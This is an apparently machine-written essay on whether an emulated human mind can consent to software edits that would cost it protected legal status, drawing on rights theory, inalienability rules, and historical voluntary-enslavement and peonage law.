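# Consent to Self-Modification and the Inalienability of an Emulated Person's Legal Status

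## Emulated persons and the edits that could cost them protected status

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular human brain into software that works closely enough like the original to think and act as that person would. Nobody has done it, but philosophers, lawyers and a small community of neuroscientists discuss it, partly because courts and legislatures would have to decide whether a successful emulation with a citizen's memories is also a citizen.

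Suppose a legislature gave emulated people a better legal standing than it gives to AI systems that engineers design or train from scratch (de novo AI). An emulated person can alter their own mind by editing its software, and some edits might take them outside the class of minds that the law protects. Should the person's consent be enough to make such a change valid, or should the status be inalienable, meaning that its holder cannot give it up even by consent?

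### What an emulation is

The standard definition of emulation goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Under this definition, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts, a model is an emulation if it produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A simulation need only match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the author's voice, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of its author's brain, and so do the messages used to build a chatbot of a dead person.

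The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds the legally relevant condition that an upload must carry an individual's memories or synaptic weights. Without them, it is a generic model. A de novo AI does not continue any individual's life, even if it learned from the writing of millions of people.

An emulation is data, whatever else it may be. Everything that distinguishes it from other minds is stored as values that specify which neurons connect, how strongly they connect, and what each is doing at the moment. If a technician copies those values and runs the copy, there are two minds with the same memories up to that point and separate lives afterwards. If she stores the copy without running it, the person can be restarted from that saved state. If she changes the values, she has edited the mind.

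Precise editing would be much harder than copying, since neuroscientists cannot yet infer what a circuit does from its structure alone, and nobody knows which parameter values make up a person's boredom. But copying lets an engineer try an edit, look at the result and go back. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that does this to a fictional emulation, Emma. It adjusts her parameters, tests her, erases her memory of the test and tries again, over billions of subjective years. The company also rolls her back to earlier states, because it has found that she does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap and a holiday. Emma is a borderline case under the Carboncopies condition because her makers averaged the scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a continuation of any particular person.

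Human emulation remains far off. The largest whole-brain wiring map so far covers a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons across its central nervous system, and it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and mapping all their synapses is far beyond present technical and economic means, according to a recent review reported in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*. A map alone would not be enough, and no method yet records the individual spikes of nearly all the neurons in a whole brain, in any organism. Zanichelli and colleagues describe current models as severely short of data. The gap between a wiring map and a working mind became clear in March 2026, when Andregg (2026) claimed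 in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his startup, Eon Systems, had uploaded a fly. The virtual fly walked and groomed, but *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only chose among a few behaviours, which ready-made controllers in the body model then carried out. Within weeks another team had trained a worm's wiring diagram to walk a fly's body, and Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The "digital twin" in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) is instead an AI model that Stanford researchers plan to train on brain imaging from about 100 people, and it will be too coarse to show single neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few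 decades away. Bradley and Saad think it will take decades, if it happens at all, but allow that AI could speed up the research.

### Reasons for favouring emulations, and two principles against

The simplest reason to rank an emulation above a de novo AI of equal ability is its human origin. It was copied from a person, and it may have a spouse or children who recognise it. Its origin is also evidence about whether it has subjective experience. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The respondents judged brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of subjective experience in principle, though they expected machine-learning systems to achieve it first. The sample probably leaned towards people who take digital minds seriously. Even so, a legislature unsure which software has experiences has some reason to begin with emulations,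 because they are copied from brains that have them.

Continuity with a citizen would be a stronger reason for protecting an emulation if that continuity were certain. Imagine that a woman has her brain scanned at death and an emulation wakes with her memories, her debts and her marriage. If the emulation is the same person, a state that denies it legal standing has taken that standing from a citizen. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that emulation can be a form of survival, much like waking from a coma. But *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), on preserving people for possible revival, describes emulation as highly polarizing even in that field, because many doubt that a person's own experience would continue. Copying adds another difficulty, because two emulations of one woman would have equal claims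 to her single vote.

Lawmakers might also trust an emulation's motives because they know what human beings want and fear. Zanichelli and colleagues record the hope that AI with a human-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats an emulation as, in a sense, an aligned or mostly aligned artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level abilities in all areas. But the essay also notes that an emulation can modify itself, and that an uploaded human with altered, accelerated thought could be both very powerful and disconnected from humanity.

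Whether an edit can cost an emulation its protected status depends on why the law protects it. A law based on origin alone would protect every successor of a human scan, however strange, because no edit changes where a mind came from. But an edit could remove a mind's familiar motives in an afternoon, and might also break its continuity with the original citizen. A legislature that favours emulations for those motives therefore has to set a limit on how far they may change, and an emulation edited past that limit would lose its protected status.

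Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose two principles to guard against unfair discrimination, and both count against any such preference. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on, neurons or silicon. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist. The first principle supports any claim by emulations to equality with biological humans, while the second implies that they do not rank above a de novo AI that matches them in function and experience.

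Bostrom and Shulman allow for exceptions. On some theories, moral status depends partly on relationships. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren, for example, argues that human babies and pets have a higher status than their capacities alone would give them, because of their ties to people. Equal moral status also does not always require equal treatment. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers' children, and a state might limit the political power of minds that someone had illegally copied in bulk, to discourage such copying.

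These exceptions do not easily justify an unconditional preference for emulations, because de novo AI systems can also form relationships with people, and the worry about mass copying applies to emulations as much as to other software. The argument from evidence is stronger. The ontogeny principle applies to minds that are alike in experience, and nobody can yet establish that an emulation and a de novo AI are. This uncertainty would justify a provisional preference for emulations that weakens as the science of consciousness improves.

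### What the law provides now

No legal system grants emulations any status today. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for any kind of digital mind. Muzyka (2014), in *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, raised the question of personhood for both AIs and emulations, but legislators have considered it only for AIs, and mostly to rule it out.

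Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Four have passed. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) barred government entities from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's 2026 act excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person," according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). An Ohio bill would go beyond personhood and declare AI systems "nonsentient," as quoted in Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that all these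 laws close the question permanently while research on AI cognition is still coming in, though a later legislature could repeal them if it chose to.

The sponsors of the bans seem to have had chatbots in mind. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, compared AI to a hammer and complained of people trying to marry their AI companions. Whether the bans would also cover an emulation depends largely on how a court reads "artificial intelligence." If the court defined AI by what it is and does, an emulation would count, because it is software that reasons. If the court considered where the intelligence came from, the emulation's lawyer could argue that nobody designed it and that engineers merely copied it from a citizen. The first reading seems likelier, given how categorical the bans are. Even if the second prevailed, falling outside the definition of AI would not make the emulation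 a natural person.

Human origin may still matter to these legislatures. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that the states with laws against AI personhood have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Lawmakers who put human origin before present mental capacity could conceivably be open to an emulation's claim to personhood, but they could just as easily consider a brain scan no more human than a photograph.

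Existing contract law offers little protection to people who sign away their legal personhood before being emulated. In 2021 the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examined this problem in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, using the television comedy *Upload*. Dying customers in the series accept a company's terms of service and wake as software that cannot own property or make contracts. The scholars argue that Californian courts would uphold the terms. Unequal bargaining power alone would not invalidate them; the result must also be overly harsh or one-sided, and a court that does not see the upload as a person will not count what happens to it as harsh. An upload that has lost legal personhood this way also has no means of challenging the loss.

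### Mara and the employer's offer

Under a more generous legal system, an emulation named Mara might have a vote, own the hardware she runs on and have a right not to be edited without her consent. The law might reserve this protected status for minds within a set human range. An employer could then offer to pay her for an edit that would remove her boredom and her concern for her own long-term plans, and take her outside that range.

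The employer has an obvious motive, since boredom drives people out of repetitive jobs and plans give them a reason to save, bargain and resign. Bostrom and Shulman expect a market for this kind of compliance, and they doubt that informed consent reliably protects even minds as capable as a human adult's. Mara's legal status would fall as soon as the edit took effect, even though the edit need not make her less intelligent or less able to suffer. If moral status depends on functionality and experience, as Bostrom and Shulman's two principles suggest, it is far from clear that the edit would lower hers.

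In version one, Mara edits only herself, leaving a single edited successor who has no vote and does not own the machine she runs on. The successor has also lost the right to refuse further edits, so the employer needs Mara's agreement only once. To earn her fee, Mara has to stop caring about the plans she might have spent it on.

In version two, Mara makes a copy of herself and has the copy edited. The original Mara keeps her vote, her hardware and the money. If the copy runs for even an hour before the edit, she is a second mind within the human range, with her own right to refuse, even though she will remember having agreed. If a technician edits the stored copy before anyone runs it, the only mind that consented is the original Mara, who loses nothing.

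Version three begins like version one, but the edited Mara then makes copies of herself. The employer has paid to alter the mind that makes this decision, and that mind no longer weighs its own long-term future. She may make ten copies or a hundred thousand. Each copy starts outside the range and remembers Mara's agreement as its own, but none has ever held the status she gave up.

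## What makes a legal status inalienable and how it can still be lost

Mara's contract pays her to undergo an edit. She loses her vote, her hardware and her right to refuse further edits as a result, though she never renounces any of them. If the statute called her protected status inalienable, a court would have to decide whether that word covered what she did, and philosophers and lawyers have given it several meanings.

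### Ways of parting with a right

Feinberg (1977) draws the fullest set of distinctions in a lecture, *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. He wanted to show that people could have an inalienable right to life, as the American founders held, and still be free to choose death. To do so, he had to separate several things people do with rights that ordinary speech does not distinguish.

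Feinberg calls a right discretionary if it leaves the choice to the holder. A woman with a right to go to Boston may go to Chicago instead, or stay at home, and nobody may interfere with her choice. A mandatory right permits only one course. A child has a right to attend school, so nobody may shut her out, but she also has a duty to attend. Feinberg thinks mandatory rights are reasonable for children but demeaning for autonomous adults. If Mara had a mandatory right to a mind within the human range, she would have a duty to keep her mind there, and the edit itself would be unlawful.

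People also lose rights without choosing to. A negligent driver, for example, forfeits his licence as a predictable result of his own fault. A right can be forfeitable in this way even if it is inalienable, meaning that its holder cannot give it away voluntarily. Locke and Blackstone thought this was true of the right to life, which a person could forfeit by murdering someone, for instance.

The state may also be able to cancel an inalienable right. In *Inalienable rights*, Richards (1969) concluded from the eighteenth-century bills of rights that their drafters meant only that nobody can voluntarily relinquish such a right, and did not think the rights were unlimited. Natural-rights writers tended to use a different word, "indefeasible", for a right that others cannot take from its holder. A legislature could therefore call Mara's status inalienable and repeal it the following year without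 contradicting itself.

Finally, Feinberg distinguishes waiving a right from relinquishing it. A landowner who invites a stranger in waives her right to keep him out, and she can later send him away. Feinberg also imagines a man who locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for someone to bring food every morning at nine. If he wants to leave at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours, but he can then get out, because he gave up his liberty for a time and kept the right to it. A man who sells himself into permanent slavery for a million dollars, payable to his favourite cause, relinquishes the right itself, and from then on he can come and go only as his master allows.

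Feinberg distinguishes an inalienable thing from an inalienable right to that thing. As he reads the founders, the right to life is inalienable, but the holder may give up life itself. A patient who asks a doctor to end her life is exercising her right. She would give up the right only if she gave someone irrevocable permission to kill her whenever he liked.

In Mara's case, the thing is a mind within the human range, and the right is her protected status. A law on Feinberg's model would let her alter that mind but preserve her status. Whether the right outlasts the choice hardly matters to a euthanasia patient, since she is dead. After Mara's edit it does matter, because the edited mind could still use the vote and the right to refuse.

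### Consent, encroachment and legal power

*Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (Barnett, 1986) defines a right as inalienable if its holder's consent is not enough to extinguish it or transfer it to someone else. Barnett was explaining why a court should order a singer who breaks her contract to pay damages but not to sing. On his account, she can transfer a right to her money, payable if she fails to perform, but not control over her own person.

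McConnell (2000), in *Inalienable Rights*, instead calls a right inalienable if even the holder's consent does not justify others in encroaching on it. Suppose a technician edits Mara at her request. Under Barnett's definition, her agreement has not ended her status. Under McConnell's, if the inalienable right is a right to keep a mind within the human range, her consent did not justify the technician's edit.

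Both definitions are hard to apply to an emulation who makes the change herself, because nobody else has encroached on anything. The law could condemn her only if she owed herself a duty that she could not release herself from, and Feinberg notes that many writers since Aristotle have found that idea incoherent or paradoxical.

*Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (Chwang, 2008), a paper in medical ethics, uses the term more strictly. It equates alienating a right with waiving it, so the holder of an inalienable right may not even waive it. If Mara's right not to be edited without her consent were inalienable in this sense, she could not agree to any edit, including the repair of a fault in her own memory. Feinberg's usage avoids this odd result, because Mara can waive the right for one repair and keep it for the next.

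The most exact vocabulary comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 distinguished a claim, which matches a duty in someone else, from a power, which is the ability to change legal relations. The owner of a house, for example, has a power to transfer it by signing a deed. Hohfeld called the lack of a power a disability, a term that here has nothing to do with impairment. A person whose legal position someone else lacks the power to change has an immunity. If Mara's status is inalienable, she is under a disability and nothing she signs can end that status. If it is indefeasible, the state is under a disability and cannot end her status, so Mara has an immunity.

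It is less clear whether an edit is an exercise of power. Under Hohfeld's broad definition, a person has the power to make any legal change that follows from facts they control at will, so a man who cuts his tax bill by moving across a county line has exercised a power. Later jurists, including Joseph Raz, limited the term to acts that the law gives effect to because people do them in order to change their legal position. Mara's edit is an exercise of power under Hohfeld's definition, but under the narrower one she has only changed a fact that has legal consequences. A court reading a statute that says an emulation "has no power to renounce" its status would probably take the narrower view and look for something like a declaration.

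### A status rule with two conditions

Suppose the statute grants protected status by this rule:

S(x) = 1 if and only if H(x) = 1 and Q(x) = 1

S(x) = 1 means that the mind x has protected status, H(x) = 1 means that x has human origin, and Q(x) = 1 means that x is within the permitted range. H depends on x's past, while Q depends on its present state.

The rule as written does not allow for renunciation. A legislature that wanted emulations to be able to sign their status away would have to add a third condition, that x has not validly renounced it. Omitting that condition makes the status inalienable in Barnett's sense, but the status can still end if either of the existing conditions, H or Q, is no longer met.

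An emulation might therefore lose its status by declaration, if the law permits one; by an edit that makes Q false; or by exclusion, if the law denies that a successor has human origin. For example, if the statute defined human origin as a direct scan of a biological brain, Mara would meet the definition, but every copy of her would lack the status from the start, even an unedited one with identical synaptic weights, because it came from a file.

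Loss by edit fits none of Feinberg's categories. Mara does not hand over her status, she commits no offence, and the state does not cancel it. The status lapses because a fact it depended on has changed. Many rights in ordinary law work this way. In the United States, a widow cannot sell or assign her Social Security benefit, but she generally loses it if she remarries before sixty. She can usually get it back if the new marriage ends.

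Mara could, in theory, recover her status in the same way. If someone restored her from a saved state, Q would be true again and she would hold the status without applying. But her edited successor has no right to be restored and may be running on the employer's machine.

Barnett noticed this gap for biological people and discusses mind-altering drugs, brainwashing and psychosurgery in his notes. He argues that a promise to undergo a procedure that makes one dependent on someone else would be unenforceable, because the person making it is trying to transfer the right to decide whether to submit. But if the person goes ahead voluntarily, third parties might have no right to stop it by force. Barnett compares the result to a nonfatal suicide, after which the "master" becomes a guardian with legal responsibility for a ward. On this view, Mara could back out until the technician ran the edit.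 Afterwards she would be the ward of her employer, who profits from her condition and is therefore a poor choice of guardian.

Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, uses the same possibility for the opposite purpose, to argue that the law should enforce contracts of voluntary slavery. His fellow libertarian Murray Rothbard had objected that nobody can sell himself, because nobody can get rid of his own will. Block replies that a frontal lobotomy would do it, and that a future pill might turn people into automatons, so the obstacle is only technical. The obstacle would be smaller still for an emulation, because the employer would need to remove only the parts of Mara's will that cause him trouble.

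The range condition also harms emulations that never agreed to anything. If an employer edits Mara without asking her and the edit makes Q false, she loses her protected status and, with it, the legal standing to complain. A criminal ban on such edits would punish the employer but leave her without that status. To protect her fully, the statute would have to provide that status, once acquired, does not depend on Q, and that copies and edited successors inherit H. Dropping Q would also spare the courts from deciding when, in a long series of small edits, it became false.

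### Personhood without a test of mind

Human rights law already protects the legal status of biological human beings regardless of their mental capacity. Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to recognition everywhere as a person before the law. Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) makes this a treaty obligation, which governments may not suspend even in a public emergency. Neither article sets a test of memory, reasoning or self-control. A woman with advanced dementia who no longer recognises her children is still a person before the law. She owns her house, can inherit from her brother, and can sue a carer who steals from her, with someone acting on her behalf.

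The judge's illness may affect her ability to make her own legal decisions. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) limits that effect. It repeats the right to recognition, adds that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to support them in using it. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that a deficit in mental capacity never justifies taking legal capacity away. Many governments disagree. Canada and Australia, for example, ratified the convention with declarations that it allows others to make decisions for a person in some circumstances. Both sides accept that the judge is still a person, but they disagree about who can decide matters such as what happens to her house.

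The cause of the decline makes no difference either. A man who wrecks his memory through decades of heavy drinking remains a person before the law as securely as one who has had a stroke, even if he knew the drinking was damaging his memory. In the notation above, the rule for living biological people is S(x) = 1 if and only if H(x) = 1.

These treaties show that a legal system can function with a status that does not depend on the state of its holder's mind. Their drafters used "everyone" to mean human beings, and the treaties do not settle whether the word includes emulations.

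Under older English common law, by contrast, a man who took his vows as a monk suffered civil death. According to Blackstone's *Commentaries*, he could make a will on entering the monastery, as a dying man might, and if he made none, the authorities administered his goods as though he had died without one. His heir took his land at once. Medieval English law thus came close to a case Feinberg imagines to illustrate giving up the right to property itself, in which the state enforces a mendicant's vow of poverty for life.

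A monk's vow once ended his legal existence because the law gave his declaration that effect, even though the vow changed neither his mind nor his origin. Convicts also suffered this civil death, by forfeiture. France abolished the penalty in 1854, and Rhode Island kept a version for prisoners serving life sentences until its supreme court struck it down in 2022. A nun who takes a vow of poverty today binds herself under her church's rules, but the state still regards her as a person who can own property.

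### When nothing human is left

Under a rule based on origin alone, Mara's successor might keep her vote even after edits had left it with none of her memories, no feelings that a human being would recognise and no interest in other people. A company could also abuse the rule by buying a volunteer's scan and overwriting it piece by piece with the parameters of its own de novo AI, which would give its product a citizen's legal status.

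Tzimas (2025) gives this worry a theoretical basis in *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads*, a defence of human-centred law. He argues that legal systems depend on a clear line between human beings and everything "other-than-human". Human rights treaties never define "human", he observes, because their drafters assumed that everyone knows a human being on sight. He would let informed adults enhance themselves within wide limits, accepting lifespans of 125 years and implants that modestly raise intelligence, provided everyone had access to them. But he would not allow any change that left it uncertain whether the subject was still human.

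Uploading already crosses the line Tzimas draws, because it detaches the mind from the natural world. Tzimas thinks nobody could be sure whether the result was the same person, or a person at all. On his view, Mara has no human origin in any sense the law can use, so the question of what her edit does to her status doesn't arise.

Tzimas's appeal to certainty is weaker once a legislature has decided to admit emulations. Scan records can usually show where a mind came from, whereas a range test would require experts to measure the mind and lawyers to argue over the measurements, and the result could change with the next software update. A rule based on origin therefore draws a clearer line. Tzimas could still object that this line no longer marks anything human beings have in common, and the objection has some force in the case of the most heavily edited minds.

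It has less force if it rests on what a mind is made of. Researchers have tried prototypes of a brain implant in patients with depression. The implant infers a patient's mood from her brain signals, and learning algorithms decide when and how strongly to stimulate her brain to improve it. There is a good argument that such a device can become part of the person. To be a person with full legal capacity, she needs certain mental abilities, such as self-control and basic stability. If the implant helps to produce them, then either it is part of her or the abilities are not really hers. Requiring every part of a person to be organic would be arbitrary, since few people would exclude a pacemaker or an artificial hip on that ground.

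If the law treated the implant as part of the patient, someone who deliberately broke it would be assaulting her as well as damaging a machine. The manufacturer could not own the implant, or use copyright to stop her from altering its code, because nobody may own part of another person. She would also be legally responsible for what she did under its influence, as long as she could still control her actions.

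If the same reasoning applies to emulations, a module that the employer installs in Mara becomes part of her, and no software licence gives him a property right in it. But this reasoning depends on the device supporting a person's abilities. It is a reason for Mara to keep her status through additions and replacements, not for a mind to keep its status after edits have removed those abilities.

For such a mind, the better comparison is the judge with dementia, who keeps her personhood even though someone else may come to exercise some of her rights. A legislature could divide Mara's status similarly. Protection from being owned, or from being edited without consent, would depend only on origin, while the right to vote and make contracts could depend on competence. Some countries already withhold the vote from people under guardianship, though the disability committee objects to this. Mara's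 own successor would probably pass a competence test. The company with the overwritten scan would find the scheme less attractive, because it would have paid for a system it could not own.

Dividing the status would not deal with a company that wanted a loyal and competent voter more than it wanted property. To address this, the law could require some continuity between each version and the one before, and treat wholesale overwriting as the death of the emulated person. This would bring back a condition on the mind, but a looser one than Q. A successor could differ from ordinary humans to any degree, as long as it developed from its predecessor instead of simply replacing it.

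### Keeping the power to take it back

So far the choice has been between a status that its holder can give up and one that she cannot. Contract and property lawyers draw a similar distinction, which comes from a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman, 2019) summarises the article's scheme. A property rule protects a watch, so nobody may take it without the owner's consent, but she may sell it at any price she accepts. A liability rule sometimes protects land against pollution, so a factory may pollute it without the owner's permission but must pay for the harm. An inalienability rule protects a vote or a kidney, which the holder may not sell. She may still give the kidney away, so the rule can forbid a sale without forbidding every transfer.

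A property rule would require Mara's employer to buy her agreement before editing her. A liability rule would let him edit her without her agreement and compensate her afterwards, which would make her right to refuse nearly worthless. An inalienability rule would void the sale even if she agreed to it, and governments usually enforce such rules by prosecuting one or both parties.

Porat and Sugarman propose a fourth rule, limited inalienability. The holder may transfer her entitlement but keeps a right to revoke the transfer, and she cannot give up that right. If she revokes, she returns what she received and pays no penalty.

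Porat and Sugarman's main example is surrogacy. Most jurisdictions let a woman carry a child for a couple only if she receives no more than her costs. Under limited inalienability she could charge a market fee, and until she handed the child over she could change her mind, either by ending the pregnancy within the limits of abortion law or by deciding to keep the baby. Porat and Sugarman expect the rule to improve her position before she signs anything. Because a late change of mind would hurt the couple most, they would have good reason to tell her all they could about what to expect, to look for someone already sure of her decision, and to pay generously. Porat and Sugarman concede that the couple may end up worse off than under either of the simpler rules.

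Medical research already works much this way. *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (McConnell, 2010) cites the Declaration of Helsinki, the Belmont Report and the American regulations known as the Common Rule, all of which say that participants may leave a study at any time. Chwang argues that participants may sometimes waive this right. Spillman and Sade proposed in 2007 that trials of animal-to-human transplants should require participants to waive it, because an infection that crossed from the animal could endanger the public. Leaving a study does not remove a drug or a transplanted pig kidney from a volunteer's body.

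An edit has the same problem. If Mara revokes before the technician starts, she returns the fee and her mind is unchanged. If her successor revokes afterwards, the contract ends but the mind stays edited, and undoing the edit requires a saved state and someone obliged to run it. Porat and Sugarman acknowledge that their rule works badly when there is little time to revoke, and an edit might take seconds. A law modelled on their rule would have to make restoration part of the right to revoke.

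The surrogate also uses her own judgement, improved by some months of experience, to decide whether to revoke. Porat and Sugarman count a change in preferences and values among the reasons a person might want to undo a transfer. Mara's edit would change her preferences in a way that makes revocation less likely, because her successor would keep the power to revoke but no longer care about the long-term plans that might lead her to use it. A couple who want to reduce the risk of revocation have to pay the surrogate more or choose her more carefully, whereas Mara's employer can reduce it by how it designs the edit.

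## Laws against agreeing to become a slave

No court has decided a case like Mara's, but courts and legislatures have long dealt with free adults who agreed to become slaves. A few legal systems upheld such agreements. Modern law does not, and it usually lets the worker leave regardless of what she has signed. That remedy works only if she wants to leave.

### Where the law allowed it

Roman law is the usual example of a system that permitted self-sale. Ellerman's *Rights Inalienable even with consent* lists an explicit self-sale contract among the routes into slavery in Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook that had the force of law. The rule in the *Institutes* is narrower. A free man over twenty became a slave if he let someone sell him in order to share the price. The rule was aimed at a fraud in which a man sold his accomplice to an unsuspecting buyer, the accomplice then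 proved that he was free, and the two split the money. Roman law punished the accomplice by refusing to hear his claim to freedom. Otherwise, according to the jurist Callistratus, a private agreement could not make anyone a slave. In practice, though, a poor man who wanted a master could presumably get one by accepting a share of the price.

A rule in the Book of Exodus depends much more on consent. A Hebrew slave went free in the seventh year, but if his master had given him a wife, she and their children stayed behind. If he declared that he would not leave them, the master pierced his ear and kept him for life.

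Some free Black Americans faced a similar choice in the 1850s. In February 1856 Virginia became the first Southern state to pass a general law on what it called voluntary enslavement, as Emily West (2020) recounts in *Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests*. A free Black man over twenty-one, or a woman over eighteen, could petition to belong to a master of their choice. The court set a price for the petitioner, and the master paid half to the court and gave a bond for the rest. The petitioner then had the same legal status as someone born a slave. Virginian children took their mother's status, so any child a woman had after she was enslaved this way was also a slave.

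Six more states passed similar laws before the Civil War: Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Maryland, Tennessee and Texas. South Carolina and Georgia allowed enslavement by special act in individual cases, which probably explains why West's earlier book, *Family or freedom*, counts nine states.

Very few people used these laws. About a quarter of a million free Black people lived in the South in 1860, and West found only 143 petitions. Ted Maris-Wolf found 110 petitioners in Virginia's county court records. Most petitioners seem to have wanted to stay with their families. Walker Fitch, a labourer of about twenty-one, told the Virginia legislature in 1861 that he was "weary of freedom" and wished to belong to Michael Harman, who already owned his wife and children. Fitch had worked for Harman for several years but lived in a separate household with his mother and sister. As Harman's slave, he could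 have lived with his wife. But the whole petition is in Harman's handwriting, and West suspects that Harman may simply have wanted a young labourer without paying for one. No record survives of the outcome or of Fitch's own account of his reasons.

State governments made freedom harder to keep. From 1806, Virginia required newly freed people to leave within a year or lose their liberty, unless county officials let them stay. Arkansas went furthest, ordering every free Black person in 1859 to leave by the start of 1860 unless they chose an owner. Sheriffs could arrest those who did neither and hire them out to the highest bidder. Most of the roughly 700 free Black people in the state fled. Robert Deam, aged fifty-five, stayed, and the Pulaski County sheriff arrested him. In open court, Deam "selected" Thomas Yell as his owner. He had been living in Yell's household ten years earlier. The court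 valued Deam at $250, and Yell paid half. Yell's slaves that year included a woman of sixty who may have been Deam's wife.

AAIHS's *A Black Woman's Story of Sacrifice and Survival* also mentions people who gave up their freedom because of poverty, in exchange for food and shelter. But in Deam's case, the state had created the danger that slavery protected him from. A legislature could do the same to emulations by making protected status burdensome or dangerous to hold, then treating each surrender of it as a free choice.

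### The Thirteenth Amendment and the right to quit

The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) ended these statutes. It abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude" throughout the United States, except as punishment for a crime, and it applies to private employers as well as governments. Because "involuntary" qualifies only servitude, nobody can make slavery lawful by agreeing to it. But the wording leaves unclear whether servitude is involuntary when a worker agrees to it and later changes his mind.

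In the Peonage Act of 1867, Congress made it a crime to hold anyone in peonage, which is compelled work in payment of a debt. The Act also voided every state law that enforced such service, "voluntary or involuntary". In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court explained that those words describe only how peonage begins. A debtor may agree to work off what he owes, but he can stop at any time, though he may have to pay damages.

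In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), eight years before *Clyatt*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against several sailors who had signed on to a merchant ship, the *Arago*, and left her in Oregon. Officials had arrested them and taken them back on board, where they refused to work. The Court considered whether service has to be voluntary throughout or only at its start. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Labor Contracts Are Not Considered Involuntary Servitude*, it reasoned that nobody was forcing the men to work because they had signed contracts. The Court also relied on a long tradition of treating seamen as a special case, which limited what the decision meant for workers on land. Congress ended the exception for merchant sailors in the Seamen's Act of 1915, which Offbeat Oregon attributes to public anger at the ruling.

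In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court established that most workers cannot be forced to keep working because they once agreed to. Lonzo Bailey, a Black labourer in Alabama, took a $15 advance and agreed to work for a year at $12 a month, with $1.25 of each month's pay going towards the debt. He left after about a month. Under Alabama law, leaving without repaying the advance was enough evidence to convict him of having intended fraud from the start, and a rule of evidence kept him from testifying about his own unspoken intentions. The trial court fined him $30, with 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay the fine and costs. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a worker's earlier agreement does not make forced service any less involuntary. Bailey's contract made him liable for the employer's loss but could not oblige him to go on working. The Court said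 that race had no bearing on the case, though the law professor Noah Zatz, in *State Power and the Construction of Contractual Freedom*, regards it as a race case too.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He argued that the state should prohibit a labour contract if it is unfair, but if it is fair, he saw no reason why the state should not help enforce it. He accepted that the threat of prison might keep a man at work who would rather leave, but he did not think a law was bad because it was effective. Mara's employer would similarly argue that her contract is either too harsh for anyone to be allowed to sign, in which case the legislature should ban it openly, or fair enough to enforce.

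The majority's answer became clearer in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). Florida had re-enacted a law like Alabama's even after the courts had condemned the presumption of fraud. A labourer named Pollock took a $5 advance, failed to work it off and pleaded guilty without a lawyer, believing that owing money and quitting were enough to make him guilty. The judge sentenced him to a $100 fine or sixty days in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the whole statute and held that no state may make quitting work any part of a crime. Justice Robert Jackson explained that a worker's main defence against low pay and bad treatment is the right to change employers. If he cannot leave, he has no power to resist, and his employer has no incentive to treat him better. Pope (2010), in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor*, proposes turning this passage into a general test, under which the amendment would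 protect any labour right that workers need to keep that power.

### Why the treaties leave out "involuntary"

The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines a slave as a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers that go with ownership. The definition does not mention consent, and the states that joined the convention undertook to abolish slavery in all its forms.

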